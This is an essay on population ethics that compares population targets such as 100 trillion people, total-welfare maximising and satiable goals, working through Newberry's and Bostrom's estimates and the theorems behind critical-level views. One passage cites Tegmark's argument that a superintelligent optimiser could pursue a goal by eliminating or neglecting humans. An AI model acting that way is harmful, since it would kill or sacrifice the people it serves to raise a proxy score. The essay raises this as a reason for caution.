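# Population Targets, Maximised Value and Satiable Goals as the Purpose of Intelligent Life

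## Three kinds of goal: a number, a maximum and enough

Population targets, maximised value and satiable goals are three kinds of answer to what intelligent life should aim at over the very long run. A population target is a goal of reaching a stated number of people, such as 100 trillion. A maximising goal is to achieve the greatest possible amount of something, usually the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. A satiable goal, such as "everyone has a good and secure life", is one that people can meet in full, or so nearly that further resources add almost nothing. The question of what to aim at belongs mostly to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. It becomes pressing once settling other stars looks possible, because holders of the three goals would then act very differently.

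### A hundred billion people and a million stars

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a civilisation called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to live on Earth or beyond it. They may do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Suppose these people can either stay as they are or settle another million stars, and that settling would neither help nor harm anybody already alive.

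Anyone whose goal is 100 trillion people has to say whether they mean the standing population, which is the number of people alive at one time, or the cumulative population, which is everyone who ever lives. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of the field, uses the cumulative count, since the outcomes it compares cover the whole history of the universe. If lives last a century, a steady population of 100 billion has a billion births a year and passes 100 trillion cumulative lives in 100,000 years without leaving home. If the target is a standing population, the same civilisation needs a thousand times as many people and has to expand. About 100 million people at each new star would be enough. Once the target is met, it gives no reason to settle another star.

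The most familiar maximising goal is the greatest possible sum of welfare. Welfare is how well a life, or an experience, goes for the being that has it. An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes from worse to better, and the total view is the axiology that ranks them by their sum of welfare, with a greater sum being better. Greaves writes this sum as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. The sum only makes sense if the welfare scale has a zero, which philosophers usually put at the point where a life becomes worth living.

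If each new star supports its own hundred billion happy people, settling them multiplies total wellbeing about a million times. A maximiser who holds the total view therefore settles them and then keeps expanding. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled the Milky Way and stopped would have achieved one 20-billionth of the available value, assuming that nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use. By that standard, common-sense utopia forgoes almost all of the available value, though its inhabitants could not feel the loss, because a larger society would not have made any of them better off.

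Holders of a satiable goal can stay. They might want a few distant settlements as insurance against a disaster at home, but that reason runs out long before the millionth star. Common sense seems to be on their side. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper that argues against treating the prevention of extinction and comparable catastrophes as the sole priority for the long-term future, uses the same imagined civilisation as an example. It grants that from a common-sense perspective such a civilisation has at least a significant fraction of the value of the best possible future. (The paper goes on to find serious faults in the theories that people have built on this intuition.)

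An insatiable goal is one for which more resources always add substantial value, typically in proportion to their amount. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, illustrate the difference with a case in which humans receive 0.01% of all resources and the rest goes to digital minds that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently. A total utilitarian, who wants the greatest sum of welfare, gets about 99.99% of what she hoped for. Such a civilisation would be so rich that ordinary humans might get 90% or more of what they hoped for. The utilitarian still has a reason to want the humans' share, even though she would gain only 0.01% from it and they would lose nearly everything.

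One person can have both satiable and insatiable goals. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses the idea that people's self-interested wants level off quickly as they grow rich, while their moral aims keep absorbing resources at a nearly constant rate. A goal can also be satiable for each person but insatiable for everyone together. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world can stop once they are, but if a million people want this, no amount of wealth can satisfy them all. The goal that everyone has enough also becomes insatiable if the number of people keeps growing.

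### What one more person adds

The differences are easiest to see on a graph. The horizontal axis is the number of people, and the vertical axis is the value one more person adds, assuming everyone has an equally good life and the newcomer affects nobody else.

On the total view, the graph of the value added by each extra person is a flat line, because the ten-billionth person adds exactly as much as the tenth with the same welfare. The height of the line is the welfare in the added life. *Population Ethics*, part of an online introduction to utilitarianism, measures this welfare from a "neutral life", so the line lies below the axis when the added life is worse than neutral.

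Under a population target of 100 trillion, additional people add no value once the target is met. If partial progress counts, each person up to the 100-trillionth adds the same value. If only reaching the target counts, the 100-trillionth person adds all the value and everyone else adds none. In both versions, a wretched life counts as much as a happy one. A defender of the target can reply that only lives above some standard should count. That helps, but much of the target's moral importance then comes from the standard, and the defender still has to explain why the target is 100 trillion.

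For many satiable goals the line starts high and slopes down towards the axis. Greaves suggests that adding one more person perhaps seems more worthwhile if only ten people will ever live than if there are already 100 billion. For the goal to be satiable, the line has to fall fast enough that the area beneath it stays finite, as it does under a bounded value function, which is a measure of value with a ceiling, a floor or both. If the nth person adds value in proportion to 1/n, the line slopes down too slowly and the total grows like a logarithm. Every doubling of the population then adds about as much value as the doubling before it, so the total has no ceiling.

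For other satiable goals, the line lies flat along the axis from the start. If the goal is only that whoever exists should have enough, adding one more person who has enough leaves it exactly as well met as before. The philosopher Jan Narveson held a similar view. Greaves quotes his 1973 remark: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

How much these shapes matter depends on who acts on them. A human government that believed in the total view would get tired or distracted, and would have to compromise with people who disagreed. An optimiser is an agent that picks whichever available action scores highest on its goal. A pure optimiser acts on any gain, however small, so it can act as surely on a line just above the axis as on one far above it.

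### Value, duty and purpose

So far the question has been which outcomes are better. Moving from there to what people must do, and then to what a civilisation is for, requires a separate argument at each step, which is easy to overlook.

Even if a future with a million settled stars is better, it does not follow that anyone has a duty to bring it about. Greaves points out that if adding a happy person improves the world, there is presumably some moral reason to add one, but other reasons may easily override it, and nobody need have a duty to have children. A duty requires a further premise, such as maximising consequentialism, the doctrine that people ought always to do whatever has the best outcome. Many philosophers reject that doctrine but still accept that some outcomes are better than others. Robert Nozick argued for side-constraints, which forbid certain acts even when the results would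 be good, and Samuel Scheffler for prerogatives, which let people give extra weight to their own lives. On most accounts of side-constraints, a government would violate one by forcing women to bear children, even if it could fill a million stars no other way. A couple who do not want a fifth child can appeal to a prerogative. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the general point that a moral view can put a value on every outcome and still not always recommend the best one.

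Something can be good without being humanity's purpose. More good music would make the world better, but nobody concludes that humanity exists to compose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) reports wide agreement that the meaning of a person's life differs from its happiness and its moral rightness. Somebody can add meaning to her life by becoming an excellent dancer, for example, even though no duty requires it. That agreement is about individual lives, and few analytic philosophers now ask about the point of the species as a whole. Fostervold, in *Meaning, Purpose, & Belonging*, complains that they have mostly neglected purpose altogether because they assume that it must involve God or a cosmic plan. Some accounts of humanity's significance do without God, but there is less work on what a civilisation should take as its purpose than the size of the question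 would suggest.

People also organise themselves around a purpose, perhaps for many generations, and give up some other good things for it. Someone who accepts the total view could therefore doubt that a civilisation should adopt "maximise the sum of welfare" as its purpose, because the people who carried it out might misunderstand what welfare is. In a January 2026 note, the research organisation Forethought criticises utopianism, which means working out an ideal end-state for society and then aiming at it, for its bad track record. That criticism could be right even if one end-state is the best.

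It also matters where a purpose comes from. Aristotle thought that people could discover theirs. He argued that human beings have a characteristic function, the use of reason, and that a good life consists in performing it well, whatever any particular person wants. A population target looks weak on this model, since it is hard to see what fact about human nature could favour 100 trillion over 90 trillion. The total view does better, because its defenders can present it as a truth about value that holds whether or not anyone accepts it.

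Jean-Paul Sartre is the usual representative of the view that purpose is chosen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life*, he held that life is meaningless and advised people to give it meaning through their own free choices. If that is right, a civilisation could make 100 trillion its purpose simply by adopting it, and it would not matter that the number is arbitrary. But the choice would give people who preferred 100 billion no reason to change their minds, and every later generation could choose again.

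A purpose can also be imposed. In the best-known discussion of this, a 1957 lecture, Kurt Baier argued that God could not assign human beings a purpose without degrading them. Baier thought it insulting to ask a liveried servant at a garden party what his purpose is, because the question treats him like a gadget or a domestic animal. Metz (2013), in *How God could assign us a purpose without disrespect*, replies that using somebody as a means is different from using him merely as a means. A customer who pays a barber for a haircut uses him as a means, while one who holds a gun to his head uses him merely as a means. On his view, God would not disrespect people by making a request they could refuse.

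The exchange is about God, but it applies to any generation that tries to fix a goal for its descendants. Metz's reply works for a purpose that the descendants are free to drop. It works less well for a population target, because a person created to raise the count has served the purpose by being born, before having any chance to refuse. This problem does not arise with the barber. Parents who have a child partly to raise the count may still treat the child well and love it for itself, but the target alone gives them no reason to do so.

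### Four tests

Any of these goals can sound attractive in a sentence. Four tests help to compare them.

One question is whether the goal tracks what matters. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2014) considered the proposal that an artificial intelligence's final goal should be to maximise the amount of consciousness in the universe, and asked whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering are better than 9 billion happy ones. A bare headcount would also favour the 10 billion. The total view gets this case right, though its critics doubt that a sum of welfare captures everything of value. Satiable goals raise a different worry, which is that they leave out the people who could have had good lives and never will.

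Another test is whether the goal is sensible to follow at every scale. A civilisation of 100 billion could reasonably decide that it has enough people, but the same decision would be alarming if only ten people had survived a plague. Aiming for as many people as possible sounds right for those survivors, but it is much less obviously right for a civilisation that has already filled a galaxy.

The goal also has to be defensible when outcomes are uncertain. Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles: one future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. On this definition, someone who calls the future with a million settled stars a million times as good as common-sense utopia must accept that a one-in-500,000 chance of that future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee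 of common-sense utopia. Most people would refuse that bet, and a defender of the goal has to explain why they are wrong or why the goal does not require taking it.

The last test is whether the goal is safe to pursue with great power. A weak agent with a slightly mistaken goal does limited harm because it can't get far enough for the mistake to matter. Tegmark argued that only goals stated in physical quantities are sure to stay well defined as a machine grows more intelligent. He also argued that humans are not the optimal solution to any of these goals, so a superintelligent machine could do better by eliminating us. One of his examples of a quantity that looks definable is the fraction of all matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans. That is close to a population target, and a machine could pursue it exactly as stated without making any of those humans happy.

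## What a target of 100 trillion people asks for

The figure of 100 trillion comes from an estimate in *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021), which concluded that we should expect at least 100 trillion more people to live if humanity never leaves Earth. Newberry wanted to show that the future population is very large even on cautious assumptions. He did not suggest that anybody should aim for that number or stop at it.

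### Where the figure comes from

Newberry multiplies how long humanity will last by how many people will live in each century. To estimate the duration, he starts with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. He cites Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who inferred from how long humans have already survived that the yearly risk of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. Mammal species typically last one to ten million years, and mass extinctions happen once every 30 to 100 million years, which suggests a longer future. Newberry settles on a million years.

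He starts from the United Nations' projection of about 11 billion people in 2100 and assumes the population stays at that level. He considers this cautious, because almost all published estimates of how many people the Earth can support are above 4 billion, and some are in the hundreds or thousands of billions. If people live for about a century, a steady population of 11 billion means 11 billion lives per century, or 110 trillion over ten thousand centuries.

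He makes no deduction for nuclear war or other disasters of our own making, although he reports that most estimates of the chance of human extinction in the next hundred years lie between 1% and 20%. He reasons that early extinction can take away at most the million years he started with, whereas a civilisation that learned to protect itself might last for hundreds of millions of years. A 20% chance of dying out soon lowers humanity's expected lifespan by a fifth, but a 1% chance of surviving for another billion years adds ten million years to it.

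The statistics website Our World in Data reaches the same total by assuming that humanity survives another 800,000 years, which would give it the total lifespan of a typical mammal species. That works out at 125 million births a year. The total is 150 trillion if the world's population settles 50% higher, and 9.1 trillion if it settles at a billion.

Newberry's other scenarios are far larger. The Sun gives off about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so he multiplies his population by two billion to estimate the Solar System's capacity. He then extends the method to the stars of the Milky Way and to the affectable universe, the part our actions could ever reach.

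| Newberry's scenario | People alive at once | Expected duration | People who ever live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 11 billion | 1 million years | 10^14 (100 trillion) |
| Solar System | 2 × 10^19 | 2.5 billion years | 10^27 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 2.5 trillion years | 10^35 |
| Affectable universe | 10^35 | 2.5 or 50 trillion years | 10^45 or 10^46 |

Newberry calls the report a working draft that probably contains errors, and the Milky Way row seems to be one. Multiplying 2 × 10^19 people by the galaxy's 10^11 stars gives about 10^30, a hundred thousand times the number he prints. The last row has double entries because he gives two durations for the same scenario. The figure for Earth is unaffected, but the larger numbers are probably best treated as rough indications of scale. Even someone who gives the Solar System scenario a one-in-a-million chance should, by his figures, expect 10^21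 future lives from it, ten million times the proposed target.

The figure of 100 trillion also appears in a popular retelling of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), as the number of potential lives lost for every second that humanity delays settling space. The paper estimates this loss as part of an argument that preventing extinction matters even more than speed. It supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10^13 stars and that each could support 10^10 people, making 10^23 in all. Bostrom's current text gives the loss as over ten trillion potential people per second.

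The retelling probably follows an older version of the essay. The French translation on Bostrom's website, *Gâchis Astronomique*, gives the loss as 10^14 lives a second ("cent mille milliards", or 100 trillion). The German translation, *Astronomische Verschwendung*, and the current English text both give 10^13.

The current version's "over ten trillion" is correct. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so a population of 10^23 people who each live for a century has about 32 trillion births a second. Rounding to the nearest power of ten gives 100 trillion, because 32 trillion is very slightly closer to that than to ten trillion on a logarithmic scale. Bostrom seems to have rounded this way in his companion estimate for simulated minds, where 10^38 lives a century becomes about 10^29 a second. Rounding up is fine in a rough estimate, but it can make a lower bound false. The loss would exceed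 100 trillion lives a second only if people lived for less than 32 years. Bostrom adds that the exact numbers do not matter for his purposes, only that they are huge. That is fair, but the exact number does matter when someone proposes it as a goal.

### Alive at once, or ever

If 100 trillion people were alive at once, they would fill the systems of 10,000 stars at Bostrom's density of 10 billion people per star. That is a billionth of the stars in the supercluster. Newberry estimates that the Solar System alone could support 200,000 times as many people.

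If digital people count, they might not need to leave Earth. Newberry estimates that 1% of the sunlight reaching the planet could run about 140 trillion of them. His footnote allows 12 watts for each mind, but his main text says a human brain uses about 20 watts, and at that rate the same sunlight would run only 85 trillion. Whether Earth alone could meet the target with that much sunlight therefore depends on how much power a digital mind would need, which nobody can settle today.

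If the target is a cumulative total, a steady population of 10 billion on one planet, with each person living for 100 years, would reach 100 trillion in a million years. A civilisation that had filled a supercluster to Bostrom's full capacity would reach it in about three seconds. The goal could therefore describe either future. If past people count, the roughly 100 billion who have already lived make up a thousandth of the total.

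A standing target also needs a duration. Maintaining a population of 100 trillion for a million years would take 10^18 lives, far more than reaching it for one afternoon. A cumulative target needs no duration, because the number of people who have ever lived can't fall.

Longer lives would make a standing population easier to maintain but a cumulative count slower to reach. Suppose Earth can hold 10 billion people and a new treatment lets everyone live for 1,000 years instead of 100. Maintaining the population would then take only a tenth as many births, but the cumulative count would take ten million years to reach 100 trillion, rather than one million. Somebody who cared only about the cumulative count would have a reason to oppose the treatment, and even to hope that people died soon after having children. I doubt that any real supporter of the target wants this.

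The capacity of a place is also a poor guide to how many people will live there. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, tend to exaggerate the value of preventing extinction, partly because they neglect population dynamics. People do not have children in order to fill the available space, and a species could survive for a very long time with far fewer members than its planet could feed.

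Whether humanity could reach 100 trillion people depends heavily on birth rates. If women have one and a half children on average, each generation is roughly three quarters the size of the last. At that rate, with 125 million births a year at the start and 30 years between generations, only about 15 billion more people would ever be born, even if no disaster occurred. The target is more than 6,000 times that number.

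Thorstad's critics reasonably reply that families and cultures that have many children should make up a growing share of the population. Over hundreds of generations, this could bring numbers back up until resources limit them again. Capacity may therefore be a better guess at the very long-run population than today's birth rates extended for a million years. But capacity is only the population that is possible, and reaching a target still depends on whether people decide to have the children.

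### Three ways to score the count

Supporters of the target also need to decide how good an outcome is if it misses the target. Let N be the number of people, on either count, and let T be 100 trillion. An all-or-nothing target gives a score of 1 if N is at least T, and 0 otherwise. A capped target gives a score of N/T up to the target and 1 above it. A peaked target gives its highest score when N equals T. One simple version gives a score of 1 − |N − T|/T, so each extra person lowers the score as much as each missing person.

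| People | All-or-nothing | Capped | Peaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 trillion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99 trillion | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 100 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 trillion | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 200 trillion | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Until the cumulative population reaches the target, the capped and peaked versions have the same practical implications. With an all-or-nothing target, an extra person has value only if they make success more likely. If astronomers discovered that the cumulative population could never exceed 99 trillion, someone whose only goal was the full 100 trillion would have no reason to keep anybody alive.

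The work that remains after the target is met depends on how people are counted. If the target is a standing population, the work never ends, because the dead must be replaced. A sensible government with an all-or-nothing target would keep the population a few trillion above it in case of an epidemic. Under a peaked target, where value is highest at exactly 100 trillion, those extra people would reduce the value.

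With a cumulative count, the goal is over when the 100-trillionth child is born. If everyone died the next day, the all-or-nothing and capped scores would not change. The peaked score would be higher than if humanity carried on, because any later birth lowers it. A civilisation that took a peaked cumulative target literally would arrange to have no more children. (A powerful optimiser might not settle down after meeting even a capped target, if it could still make itself more certain of the count.)

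All three versions give the same ranking when the choice is between more people and better lives. A population of 100 trillion people whose lives are barely worth living scores 1 under every version, while 90 trillion people with excellent lives score 0 under the all-or-nothing version and 0.9 under the other two.

The total view ranks the two populations the other way round. If an excellent life has 100 units of welfare and a life barely worth living has 1, the smaller population has 9,000 trillion units and the larger has 100 trillion. Enough poor lives can outweigh a number of excellent ones on the total view, which people sometimes object to, but it takes a great many of them, and here the larger population has only a ninth more people. A headcount would favour the larger population even if it had just one extra person, as long as the smaller one was short of the target.

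The versions can lead to different choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a government can either guarantee 99 trillion people or take a gamble with a 1% chance of 100 trillion and a 99% chance of nobody. Someone with an all-or-nothing target who wants the highest expected score (the average of the possible scores, weighted by probability) must take the gamble, because its expected score is 0.01 and the guaranteed 99 trillion scores 0. They would take it even if the chance of success were one in a billion. Under the capped and peaked versions, the guaranteed outcome is far better, with a score of 0.99 compared with an expected score of 0.01 for the gamble.

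Philosophers usually worry about reckless gambles with extremely large prizes, but the prize here is only about 1% larger than the sure thing. The all-or-nothing version recommends the gamble because it treats 99 trillion people as no better than an empty universe, which is a good reason to reject that version.

Even if the expected number of future people is 100 trillion, humanity may be more likely to miss that target than to reach it. Suppose that 10 billion people live on Earth at a time, that each lives for a century, and that humanity faces a constant extinction risk of one in a million per year. The expected number of future lives is then 100 trillion. Reaching that number would take a million years, and humanity has only about a 37% chance of lasting that long. Under an all-or-nothing target, where reaching 100 trillion scores 1 and falling short scores 0, its expected score is therefore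 about 0.37.

The expected score under a capped target is 0.63, because futures that end early still earn partial credit. Under a peaked target it is only 0.26, because humanity would often survive well past the target and lose points for it. Humanity could raise the peaked score to 0.63 by resolving in advance to stop having children when the count reached 100 trillion. A theory that implies humanity should do this is wrong, I think because it treats a surplus of people as a failure whatever their lives are like. For most purposes, the capped target is therefore the one worth defending.

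### Objections to counting heads

The most obvious objection is that the number is arbitrary. It is round only because we count in tens. If we counted in eights and Newberry had rounded his estimate to a power of eight, it would have become about 35 trillion or 281 trillion. The calculation behind it also contains nothing that looks like a moral reason, since it combines a population projection for 2100 with an estimate of how long a species like ours survives natural disasters.

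A defender can answer that useful lines are often arbitrary. People don't suddenly become wise at eighteen, but the voting age has to be set somewhere. This answer works as long as little depends on the line's exact position. That is true of a capped target, since stopping at 99 trillion people would lose only 1% of the value, but not of an all-or-nothing target, since stopping there would lose all of it. A defender of a capped target must still explain why the 101-trillionth person adds nothing when the 99-trillionth, with exactly the same life, added as much as anyone.

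The target's failure to account for quality of life is harder to excuse, but counting only lives above some standard creates another problem. A government that wanted to raise the count cheaply would bring as many people as possible just above the standard and spend nothing on making them happier. It would also neglect people who were too ill or badly off to reach the standard at a reasonable cost. Hospitals with waiting-time targets face a milder form of this temptation, since they can improve their results by treating patients who are about to miss the deadline instead of those who need treatment most.

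A third difficulty is who counts as a person. Newberry measures the future in "human-life-equivalents" and explicitly assumes that this unit will keep its moral meaning over cosmic timescales. He needs some assumption of this kind, but it matters much more when there is a target. Bostrom calculates that 10^38 simulated minds could exist at once. If each lived for a century, 100 trillion of them would come into existence in about three millionths of a billionth of a second.

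People are harder to count if minds can be copied or paused. If someone runs the same mind on a thousand computers, that could count as a thousand people or one. If they pause it for a century, it is unclear whether it counts towards the population during that time. Whoever answers these questions effectively decides how hard the target is to meet, and anyone under pressure to meet it will favour the answers that make it easy.

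A cumulative target requires little of any one generation of parents, because a steady population of 10 billion can reach it with about two children per couple. A standing population of 100 trillion biological humans, however, requires growth. If every couple had three surviving children, growing from 10 billion people to 100 trillion would take 23 generations, or about 700 years. Most couples today want fewer than three, and the target itself gives a government no reason to respect what they want.

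Governments have harmed people in pursuit of population targets before. In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who wanted Romania to have a much larger population, banned most abortions and restricted contraception. The birth rate nearly doubled within a year, then fell back as women found ways round the law. Thousands of women died from illegal abortions over the next two decades. China's leaders set a ceiling of 1.2 billion people for the year 2000 and enforced the one-child policy with fines, forced sterilisations and forced abortions, but the 2000 census still counted more than 1.2 billion.

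These cases do not show that every population target leads to coercion. A government can pay for childcare or help couples who are struggling to conceive while still respecting people's choices. But these measures tend to have modest effects on birth rates, so a government that insists on an exact number will eventually have to choose between meeting it and respecting parents' choices. A defender of the target who puts parents' choices first accepts a limit from outside the target.

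### What a number can be good for

The best defence of a population target is that it is a means to making the future large and good. That goal is hard to act on directly, but a number lets people who disagree about ethics plan together and check their progress. A carbon budget helps in the same way, even though nobody values tonnes of carbon for their own sake and scientists may later revise the figure.

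In the classic example, Plato's *Laws*, the speakers plan a new city with exactly 5,040 households, each with its own plot of land. They choose 5,040 because it is divisible by every whole number from one to ten, which makes it easy to divide up land, taxes and military duties. This is a peaked target for a standing population of households. The magistrates encourage births when there are too few people, and discourage births or send out a colony when there are too many. The number is still somewhat arbitrary, but it serves a practical purpose, and a critic can ask whether another number would serve it better. It is hard to think of a comparable purpose for a target of 100 trillion people.

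In the early twentieth century, economists such as Edwin Cannan and Knut Wicksell developed the idea of an optimum population, usually the size at which output per head is highest. With too few people, workers cannot specialise, and with too many, each has too little land and other resources. This is also a peaked standard, but the peak is calculated and moves with technology and the economist's assumptions. In 1994 Gretchen Daily, Anne Ehrlich and Paul Ehrlich, who put more weight on environmental limits, suggested an optimum of 1.5 to 2 billion people, far fewer than were alive at the time. Their top figure is a fifty-thousandth of a standing population of 100 trillion. Henry Sidgwick had already pointed out in *The Methods of Ethics* that a utilitarian should be willing to go beyond the size with the highest average, so long as the happiness of the additional people outweighs what the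 others lose.

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon and the rocket company Blue Origin, has often said that he would like to see a trillion people living in the Solar System. He says there would then be a thousand Mozarts and a thousand Einsteins alive at any time. Many people value such genius, but population is an imperfect proxy for it. At one Mozart per billion people, there should be about eight today, and if we can't find them, more schools and music lessons might help as much as more people would.

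The benefit to each listener also levels off. Mozart left roughly 200 hours of music. The 100,000 Mozarts in a standing population of 100 trillion would leave more than 2,000 years of it, and most listeners would never hear more than a tiny part. Einsteins may be different, since a discovery can help everyone, though even they may duplicate one another's work. Bostrom similarly concedes that diversity might be part of what is good, and that each extra person might add less diversity as the population grows.

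A large population target could also serve as a proxy for safety. To have 100 trillion people alive at once at Bostrom's density, humanity would have to live in 10,000 star systems, and no single disaster short of a galactic one would then kill everybody. To reach 100 trillion cumulatively on Earth, humanity would have to avoid extinction for about a million years. Both outcomes are good, and the target gives people a reason to work towards them.

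Yet the number of people is a poor measure of safety. If ten settlements each have an independent 10% chance of failing in a given century, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. Adding more settlements would make almost no practical difference. And 100 trillion digital people on a single planet would be in more danger than a million people spread over those ten settlements. If the point is insurance, a better target would be the number of independent settlements or the chance of extinction itself.

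The same holds for any proxy. It is useful while it moves together with the thing people care about, and it becomes harmful when they can raise the proxy without raising that thing. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed something similar in monetary policy, where a statistical regularity tended to break down once officials relied on it for control. The people in charge of a population target would have to keep checking whether extra people were still making the future safer, happier or more inventive, and be willing to drop the target if they weren't. A target used this way is a milestone, and a critic who thought it a poor purpose for a civilisation might not object to it.

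In *After the Spike*, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso (2025) do not set a target population. They expect the world's population to peak within decades and then fall quickly if people keep having fewer than two children on average. They reject coercion but argue that it would be better for the population to stabilise, partly because more people make more discoveries that benefit everyone, and partly because they think it is good that people get to live good lives.

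Spears and Geruso in effect recommend a birth rate target of about two children for every two adults. This avoids several problems with a headcount target, since it applies equally at 5 billion people or 10 billion and doesn't run out when some total is reached. It still needs a separate account of what makes lives good and of what governments may do to parents, but Spears and Geruso present it as one aim among others, not as the purpose of humanity. If people followed their advice and the population settled at 10 billion, the cumulative number of people would pass 100 trillion in about a million years.

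## From "more good is better" to the largest possible population

Someone who wants the greatest sum of welfare doesn't have to defend a particular population size. If one good life makes the world better, so does the next, and so does the 100-trillionth. The argument for filling the universe with people rests on three premises: welfare matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs, an extra good life makes the world better, and these gains add up.

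### The premises

Few people think that pain matters less because it happens on another continent. Discounting the future is more common, but it has strange results. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today counts as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since future people may be richer than we are or may never exist. The total view is compatible with both reasons and only rules out caring less about a given amount of welfare because it comes later.

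The claim that an extra good life makes the world better is more controversial. Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, states that a life adds value to a population exactly when it is good for the person living it. Some people disagree because they share Narveson's neutrality about making happy people, but that neutrality is hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding Ada to the world with welfare 50 leaves it exactly as good as before, and so does adding her with welfare 80. Then the two worlds that contain Ada must be equally good, even though the second is better for her and worse for nobody.

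A defender of neutrality can reply that the worlds with and without Ada are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. That removes the contradiction, but if adding Ada is incomparable with not adding her, then adding her and giving her brother a headache may also be incomparable with not adding her, even though the headache alone would make the world worse. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy because it can keep real harms from making the world worse. Thornley proves an extreme version for theories that treat a whole range of welfare levels as neutral. On these theories, either enough mildly pleasant lives could stop a heaven from being better than a hell, or enough mildly unpleasant ones could stop a hell from being worse than a heaven.

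The idea that gains add up depends on separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice are irrelevant to which option is better. By this principle, a couple deciding whether to have a child should not need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Anyone who cares about equality for its own sake has a reason to resist separability, since whether a new person makes the world more or less equal depends on how everyone else is doing.

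### What separability leaves

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that very few theories satisfy both separability and four standard axioms. The first axiom is that raising somebody's welfare without lowering anyone else's is an improvement. The second is that it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. The third is that very slight changes in welfare don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking. The fourth is that there is a critical level of welfare, and adding a person at that level leaves a population exactly as good as it was.

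For the core of the proof, suppose that adding a person with welfare c to some population X leaves it exactly as good. Now add any other group of people, Y, to both options. The choice does not affect Y, so by separability the options are still equally good. The choice does not affect the people in X either, so we can drop them from the comparison, and Y with the extra person is exactly as good as Y without. The critical level for one population is therefore the critical level for all of them. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) also sets out this step.

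To compare two populations of different sizes, we can then add people at level c to the smaller one until the numbers match, since this changes nothing. For populations of the same size, separability and the other axioms imply that value is a sum over people. In its simplest form, the result is

V = Σ(w − c),

where w is each person's welfare and c is the critical level. If the critical level is 10 and three people have welfare 50, 30 and 5, the value is 40 + 20 − 5 = 55. The third person's life is worth living, but it counts against the population. The total view is the special case where c is zero, which makes the value 85. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) counts Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick among those who arguably held it.

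The theorem also permits a version that gives extra weight to people who are badly off, by applying the same increasing function to w and c before subtracting. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, derived this wider family from a weaker kind of separability, which requires only that the welfare of the dead not affect the ranking. They also found that their axioms rule out discounting future welfare, so the premise about adding up gives some support to the premise about time.

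None of this proves the total view, since someone can reject an axiom. But as MacAskill points out in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), anyone who rejects both the total view and critical-level views has to give up separability, and must then accept that the Egyptians sometimes matter.

### Why safety comes before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom asked what this way of valuing outcomes implies about priorities today. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so delaying space settlement would lose potential lives. On his figures, the loss is so large that bringing settlement forward by even one second seems to do more good than almost any charity could. A utilitarian might conclude that nothing is as urgent as faster technology.

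Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because a civilisation can also fail to settle space at all. Galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose the resources within reach will last a billion years and produce the same amount of welfare every year. A delay of ten million years then loses 1% of the total, as much as we would gain by raising the chance of success by one percentage point. The delays that anyone could realistically cause or prevent are far shorter. A 50-year pause would lose one part in 20 million, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than that. Bostrom therefore reduced the utilitarian's instructions to "Minimize existential risk!", where an existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential.

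People who are not utilitarians can accept the argument too. Bostrom allows welfare to include noble character, meaningful relationships and the appreciation of beauty, provided that one person's welfare does not count for less because many others are also happy. The argument still works if only some significant part of what is good adds up across people in this way.

The conclusion changes for someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. For them, sudden extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut short the life of everyone alive, by about 40 years on average. That would be a huge disaster, but of roughly the same order as poverty or disease. If people alive today might survive long enough to enjoy the resources of space, speed also matters, because more of them die of old age with every year of delay. Someone with this narrower concern therefore has to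 balance speed against safety, while a supporter of the total view should always choose safety when the two conflict.

Bostrom also assumes that future lives will be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, is less sure. He notes that Derek Parfit, who founded modern population ethics, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Some philosophers also expect the suffering that humans inflict on animals to continue and probably grow. On the total view, the enormous numbers that make a good future valuable would also make a bad one terrible, and extinction could then be better. A positive critical level makes this more likely. If the critical level is 10 and the average future life has welfare 8, each additional billion people makes the world worse, although most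 of them may be glad to be alive.

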